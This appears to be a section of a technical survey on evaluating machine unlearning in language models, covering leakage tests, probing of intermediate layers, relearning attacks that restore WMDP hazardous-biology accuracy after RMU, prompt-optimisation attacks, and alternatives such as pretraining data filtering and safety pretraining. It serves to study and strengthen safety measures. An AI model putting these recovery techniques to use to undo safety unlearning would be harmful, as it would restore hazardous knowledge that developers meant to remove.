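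After KL minimisation, DeepSeek-7B gave nonsense when asked for the forgotten postcodes and appeared to have lost them completely, but this simple procedure recovered up to 97% of them. Guessing can't explain the result, because on a model retrained without the forgotten details, the procedure did no better than ordinary questioning for postcodes and insurance numbers. The main weakness is that the postcode test covered only five people, but the same pattern appeared with the other details and with the second model, so the result is unlikely to be an accident.

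Preference optimisation, which teaches a model to say "I don't know", failed in the opposite way. Its answers remained near the top of the list, and picking the *most* likely permitted character cut the average error for years of birth from 0.82 to 0.03. NPO did better, but a broader search for postcodes still produced candidates closer to the truth than the same number of random guesses. Compressing the weights alone recovered little, so a model that passes OpenUnlearning's 4-bit test could still fail this one.

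Ordinary users usually can't see all these probabilities, but they can ask the same question many times. Most benchmarks test only the answer a model gives when it always picks the most likely token. In *Leak@k*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025) instead sample k answers at random and take the expected score of the most revealing one. They found that leakage rose sharply with k for almost all existing methods on TOFU, WMDP and a news benchmark.

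In one example, the researchers asked unlearned models for a new bus route number from a news article. The models gave the correct number, 669, at least once in 64 attempts, but so did the retain model, which was retrained without the article. A model may guess correctly given enough attempts, so the leakage that matters is the amount above the retain model's.

### Looking inside the model

Someone who has the weights can also examine the intermediate layers. In *Measure, Don't Optimize*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this for 398 unlearned models released by OpenUnlearning. They asked questions that pointed to a forgotten author without giving the author's name, and kept the cases where the model didn't produce it. They then translated the activations in the middle and later layers into words and checked whether part of the name was among the ten strongest candidates. Their score is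 0 when part of the name appears there as often as in the retain model, and 1 when it appears as often as in the original.

In 85% of the unlearned models, the name was accessible more often than in the retain model, and in 73% the difference was statistically significant. The median score was 0.62 for SimNPO and 0.00 for NPO, almost the reverse of their places in OpenUnlearning's ranking. The two results aren't directly comparable, because Dorna and colleagues ranked one tuned model per method while Song and colleagues examined every released setting. The main score also shows only that a model can still identify the person, not that it remembers the person's biography.

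The score is still informative, because models with higher scores recovered more quickly and more fully when the team fine-tuned them on other forgotten authors. It could not predict which facts would return. When the team trained models to lower the score directly, the score fell but later recovery increased, so the training had only hidden the knowledge from the test. A developer should therefore keep at least one measure out of training and tuning.

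### Which measure answers which question

| Question | Suitable measure | Main caution |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model behave as if it had never seen the data? | Forget quality and membership inference, alongside utility | Both need a retain model or comparable unseen data |
| Does the model still contain a particular passage? | ACR | A low ratio doesn't prove that the passage is gone |
| How much help does the model need to finish an answer? | Extraction strength | It misses facts that the model states in other words |
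| Does the model still favour the right fact over wrong ones? | Truth ratio | A model that passes may regain the facts quickly |
| Could a persistent user obtain the answer? | Repeated sampling | Some correct answers will be guesses, so compare with a retain model |
| Could someone with the weights recover it? | Output probabilities, intermediate layers and relearning | Withstanding one attack doesn't rule out a stronger one |

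## Judging whether hazardous knowledge has been removed

The best-known evidence against unlearning as a safety measure comes from WMDP's biology questions. RMU cut Zephyr-7B's accuracy on them from 64.4% to 29.9%, close to guessing. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) reports that fine-tuning the unlearned model on five samples from the forget set restored accuracy to 62.4%. Fine-tuning it instead on ten harmless samples from the retain set restored accuracy to 61.6%. Since so few samples can hardly teach the answers to 1,273 questions, the researchers concluded that RMU had mostly hidden the knowledge rather than removed it.

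For comparison, they also trained the model to refuse questions on the same subjects. Five samples brought that version back to 57.3% and brought a version unlearned with NPO back to 47.4%. RMU was therefore easier to undo than the refusal training it is meant to improve on, which is a serious problem for the safety case.

### A test with independent facts

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, design a test to distinguish recovering old knowledge from learning new facts. They collect facts that give no clue to one another, such as the years of unrelated events, and make the model unlearn all of them. They then fine-tune the model on 628 of these facts and test it on another 157. If the information is gone, this training can't bring the 157 back. If the method has only suppressed answers of this kind, the training may undo the suppression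 for all the facts, including the 157.

Their standard for removal is that the weights after unlearning must carry no information about the answer. In symbols, I(U(θ); Y) = 0, where θ is the original weights, U is the unlearning method, Y is the answer, and I is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. For instance, nobody should be able to tell from the weights whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949.

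Deeb and Roger applied RMU, gradient difference and training on wrong answers to Llama 3 8B. They then fine-tuned the unlearned and original models in the same way, and divided the unlearned model's accuracy on the 157 facts by the original model's. This recovery rate was at least 88% for every method on three sets of facts from pretraining: dates of twentieth-century events, MMLU questions and a version of WMDP without near-duplicates. The rate includes lucky guesses. If the original model scored 65%, for example, an 88% recovery rate would mean the unlearned model scored 57%, which is about 80% of the original margin over guessing and so still most of the knowledge.

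The result was different for facts learned by fine-tuning, here the birth years of invented people. RMU again only hid them, but the recovery rate for the other two methods was below 35%. A model that had never learned the birth years reached at most 31.2% after the same training, so those two methods can have left little recoverable knowledge. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning stores facts more superficially than pretraining does. If so, TOFU may make unlearning look more reliable than it would be for hazardous knowledge, though they tested only one dataset of fine-tuned facts.

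### Tests that may teach the answers

Kolter's group questioned this kind of evidence in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025). They argue that many tests can't show whether unlearning works, without claiming that it does. Their first objection is that a test can supply the knowledge it is meant to detect, a problem called information injection.

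A rise in accuracy after fine-tuning doesn't prove that a model has recovered information from its earlier training. Feng and colleagues demonstrated this with 2,000 multiple-choice questions they created about TOFU's invented authors, ten for each author. Phi-1.5 came out before TOFU, so it could not have learned about these authors in its original training. When they fine-tuned it on 100, 200 or 500 of the questions, its accuracy on the remaining questions rose significantly.

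Feng and colleagues attribute the rise to spurious correlations in TOFU, but they don't report whether they kept each author's ten questions together. If they drew 500 training questions at random, about 189 of the 200 authors would have had at least one question in the training data. Training on a question about an author's birthplace could then help the model answer another about the language the author writes in. Phi-1.5 may also have become better at multiple-choice questions. Whatever the cause, a fine-tuning test needs a control model that never learned the facts and receives the same training.

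The closest equivalent to that control for WMDP is in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), for which O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained models from scratch on data without most of the relevant biology. Fine-tuning these models on Wikipedia text didn't improve their accuracy on hazardous biology, and fine-tuning them on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice questions on other subjects raised it by only about two points. The RMU model gained more than 30 points from ten retain-set samples. These are different models, but the gap is so large that information injection probably doesn't explain most of the recovery.

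Feng and colleagues attribute the 62.4% figure to fine-tuning on five retain-set samples, but the samples came from the forget set. The mistake makes little difference, because fine-tuning on ten retain-set samples worked almost as well.

### Results that depend on the answer format

The second objection concerns how a tester determines the model's answer. The tester can show the model all four options and see which letter gets the highest probability, or leave out the options and compare the average log-probability per token of each answer's text. The tester can also let the model write freely and check the response.

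Łucki and colleagues used an automated search to find a 100-token prompt that raised the RMU model's accuracy to 53.9%. Feng and colleagues found that the model reached this figure only when it picked a letter, and that its open-ended answers scored 26.3%. Similarly, fine-tuning returned accuracy to its original level when they scored letters but not the text of the answers, particularly for NPO. Fine-tuning also tended to need fewer samples when its data had the same format as the unlearning data, so a tester who knows how the developer unlearned the material has an advantage.

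ACR, the compression measure from Kolter's group, was no more consistent. Feng and colleagues took 100 questions from each WMDP subject and searched for a short string that, when added to the question, would make the model give the right answer. They counted the search as a success if the string stayed within a fixed length.

| What counts as the right answer | Success after RMU, compared with the original model | Success after NPO, compared with the original model |
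|---|---|---|
| The right letter is more probable than the other three | Slightly lower | Slightly lower |
| The right letter is the most probable of all tokens | Much lower | Much lower |
| The model writes out the answer | Lower | Higher |

The results for NPO are mixed even within the third format. Its success rate rose, but the median compression ratio for biology fell from 2.50 to 1.58, which suggests that the answers became harder to extract. RMU lowered the ratio further, to 1.25.

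Some test formats are harder for every model, so a gap between a model's scores on two formats doesn't show that the knowledge is missing. O'Brien and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B, which had not undergone unlearning, got 72% when it chose among answer letters and 46% when they scored each answer's text separately.

Letter scores can also overstate knowledge. Always choosing the longest option gets 46% of WMDP's biology questions right, and three models given the options without the questions scored between 50% and 55%. The 53.9% from the optimised prompt falls in that range, so some of it may reflect cues in the options. The 62.4% after fine-tuning is harder to explain this way. O'Brien and colleagues removed the 405 questions that all three models could answer from the options alone, and the remaining 868 make a better test.

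### Could a prompt carry the answers?

Feng and colleagues also argue that the 100-token prompt might have contained the answers. Identifying one of four options takes log₂ 4 = 2 bits, so they estimate that getting 55% of 1,300 questions right requires 1,300 × 2 × 0.55 = 1,430 bits. Each token comes from a vocabulary of about 32,000, so 100 tokens can carry 100 × log₂ 32,000 ≈ 1,500 bits.

The first figure is too high, because a model with no information would still guess a quarter of the answers. Rate-distortion theory, which gives the least information needed for a certain level of accuracy, allows for this. With four equally likely answers and an error rate e, the minimum per question is

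R = log₂ 4 − H(e) − e · log₂ 3,

where H(e) = −e · log₂ e − (1 − e) · log₂(1 − e). For e = 0.45, R is about 0.29 bits, or roughly 380 bits for 1,300 questions. The prompt therefore had almost four times the necessary capacity.

However, capacity doesn't prove that the search supplied the answers. The search used only six questions, whose answers amount to 12 bits, and had no direct access to the other answers. It also compared the unlearned model's activations with the original's, which could have leaked a little more information. Most of the improvement on the other questions must still have come from the unlearned model, either from hidden knowledge or from better use of cues in the options.

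A further experiment used a more plausible way for the answers to get into the prompt. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama model on the WMDP biology test until it overfitted. They optimised a prompt on that model using seven questions, then gave the prompt to the version that had not trained on the test. That version's accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%.

This is suggestive, but neither the main text nor the appendix reports a control, such as a prompt optimised in the same way on the model before it trained on the test, or on a copy trained with shuffled answers. If such prompts had also added 14 points, the cause would have been better multiple-choice technique or easier access to existing knowledge. The experiment does show that an optimised prompt can substantially raise the score of a model that never went through unlearning, so a tester can't attribute all of the RMU model's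 24-point gain to knowledge that RMU had hidden.

### Two principles and three recommendations

Feng and colleagues propose two principles for testing unlearned models. Minimal information injection means that a test should add as little information as possible to the model. Downstream task awareness means that it should cover the ways people will use the model, including open-ended writing. According to *K-Bench*, methods that change the weights rely on question-and-answer tests as a sufficient indicator of leftover knowledge, an assumption that the second principle contradicts.

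They also make three recommendations:

- Testers should disclose an injection budget, meaning a measure of how much information an attack could add and a limit on it.
- They should report leakage in several answer formats, because a model that still produces the information in any of them has not unlearned it.
- They should use memorisation measures such as ACR as a high bar. If a text still counts as memorised, unlearning has failed, but a negative result is inconclusive.

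The budget would be hard to set. By the calculation above, a 26-token prompt could carry enough information for 55% accuracy, so a limit based on capacity would exclude almost any optimised prompt. It matters more which answers the attack had access to and whether it also raises the score of a model that never learned them. The second recommendation is easier to adopt, and it would have immediately exposed the difference between 53.9% and 26.3%.

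The first objection largely doesn't apply to Deeb and Roger's test. Its training facts are independent of the test facts, and the birth-year control confirms that training on some facts didn't teach the model the others. They had no such control for pretraining facts, and their version of WMDP may still contain cues such as answer length. But the recovery rate was also high for the dates, where the options are all years and length can't indicate the right one.

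The format objection is stronger. Deeb and Roger unlearned the facts as plain text but retrained and tested with multiple-choice questions, so their result doesn't depend on matching the unlearning format. They didn't test whether the model could state the recovered facts in open-ended answers, which would affect how useful the model is to an attacker. But success in one well-controlled format is enough to show that the weights still hold the information.

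### Why relearning is quick

Unlearning probably changes how a model uses its knowledge more than it changes the knowledge itself. Łucki and colleagues restored the RMU model's accuracy to 64.7% by altering its activations without changing any weights, and to 54.0% by disabling 0.9% of the weights. Neither method trained the model on the answers. Song and colleagues found that models with more traces of a forgotten author's name relearned faster, which is consistent with this.

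Methods designed to resist relearning have done poorly in tests. Deeb and Roger tested RepNoise, which adds noise to a model's internal representation of harmful text so that fine-tuning can't easily restore it. After trying many training settings, they recovered as much accuracy by fine-tuning the RepNoise model as by fine-tuning the original. O'Brien and colleagues tested circuit breaking, which Kolter co-developed. It pushes a model's activations on harmful text away from their original directions. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid it.

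### Never teaching the knowledge

A developer can avoid the problem by keeping hazardous texts out of pretraining. O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. Their filter flagged any document that contained at least two of 6,178 technical terms. The strong version removed every flagged document, about 8% of the pretraining data. The weak version did the same in pretraining, but in a shorter final phase a classifier could keep flagged documents.

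Accuracy on the 868 harder-to-guess biology questions fell from 43.2% to 34.7% with the strong filter and 33.9% with the weak one. General ability hardly changed. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats, more than ten times as much as defences added after training could withstand. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training, but developers must do it before training begins.

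O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms, and that someone who can run 100 steps can probably run many more. They expect good training data to be harder to obtain. The filtered models could also answer questions about hazardous biology when the prompt included a relevant passage, so filtering doesn't protect a model that can search for the material. Adding circuit breaking helped, but no combination of defenses withstood fine-tuning and a supplied passage together.

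Filtering also depends on accurate labels. In one check, more than half of the documents that the keyword list flagged were harmless. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, try to tolerate such errors by confining the unwanted knowledge to a reserved part of the model:

1. Text with a hazardous label updates only the reserved weights.
2. Text with a safe label passes through the model with those weights set to zero, so the rest of the model learns to work without them.
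3. Text without a clear label can update everything. In practice, unlabelled hazardous text mostly changes the reserved weights.
4. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero permanently.

The researchers trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia, with biology as the subject to remove. After removal, the model needed 92 million tokens of biology text to match an ordinary model's performance on biology. A model unlearned with RMU needed 13 million, and models trained on filtered data needed 85 to 92 million. The method thus matched strict filtering on resistance to relearning, and it preserved more general knowledge for the same amount of forgetting. It needed about 6% more computation, and the result may not hold for models hundreds of times larger.

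### Safety pretraining

Kolter's group has also moved safety work into pretraining, but *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) keeps most of the information in harmful texts and changes how it is presented to the model. The researchers used a language model to rewrite such texts with explanations of the dangers, and turned the worst into refusals and moral lessons. They also inserted a warning tag into unsafe passages. When the trained model generates text, a search procedure discards continuations that are likely to lead to the tag.

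They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters, fine-tuned them on harmless mathematics problems, and measured how often they complied with harmful requests. Each row from the third onwards adds to the one before.

| Pretraining data | Compliance with harmful requests |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest texts | 43.8% |
| Rewritten harmful texts added | 33.6% |
| Refusals added | 25.1% |
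| Moral lessons added | 20.0% |
| Warning tags and the search procedure added | 8.4% |

Maini and colleagues start from the premise that "alignment is not unlearning", meaning that training a finished model to behave well leaves what it learned earlier in place. They cite the unlearning literature, including TOFU and the ACR paper, as evidence that removal is difficult, if not impossible. Feng and colleagues, in a paper Kolter also co-wrote that year, consider much of the evidence for that view inconclusive. The 8.4% figure doesn't depend on who is right, because it measures a model's willingness to help rather than whether it holds hazardous knowledge.

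That distinction may also explain why training on only the safest texts made compliance worse here, while filtering worked for O'Brien and colleagues. They suggest that filtering can keep a model from learning precise facts, which come from a small share of documents, but not from developing a general tendency such as complying with harmful requests. When they tested a filtered model from Kolter's group, it resisted harmful fine-tuning only slightly better than the unfiltered one and was more vulnerable to prompts containing examples of compliance.

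A follow-up paper, *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), varied when the rewritten texts and refusals first appeared. All five authors, including Kolter, had worked on the earlier paper. With ordinary text generation, models that saw only safe text for the first 20% or 60% of pretraining were the safest before any further training, while those that saw only safe text throughout were the least safe. With the tag-based search, introducing the rewritten texts and refusals at the beginning worked best. Average scores on general benchmarks stayed between 35.6% and 37.2%.

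The main obstacle to safety pretraining is cost, since a developer must repeat it for every new model. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) calls this prohibitively expensive and finds that safety-pretrained models are less capable overall than models given safety training after pretraining. It explores using a small safety-pretrained model to teach other models, so that developers would not have to safety-pretrain each one.
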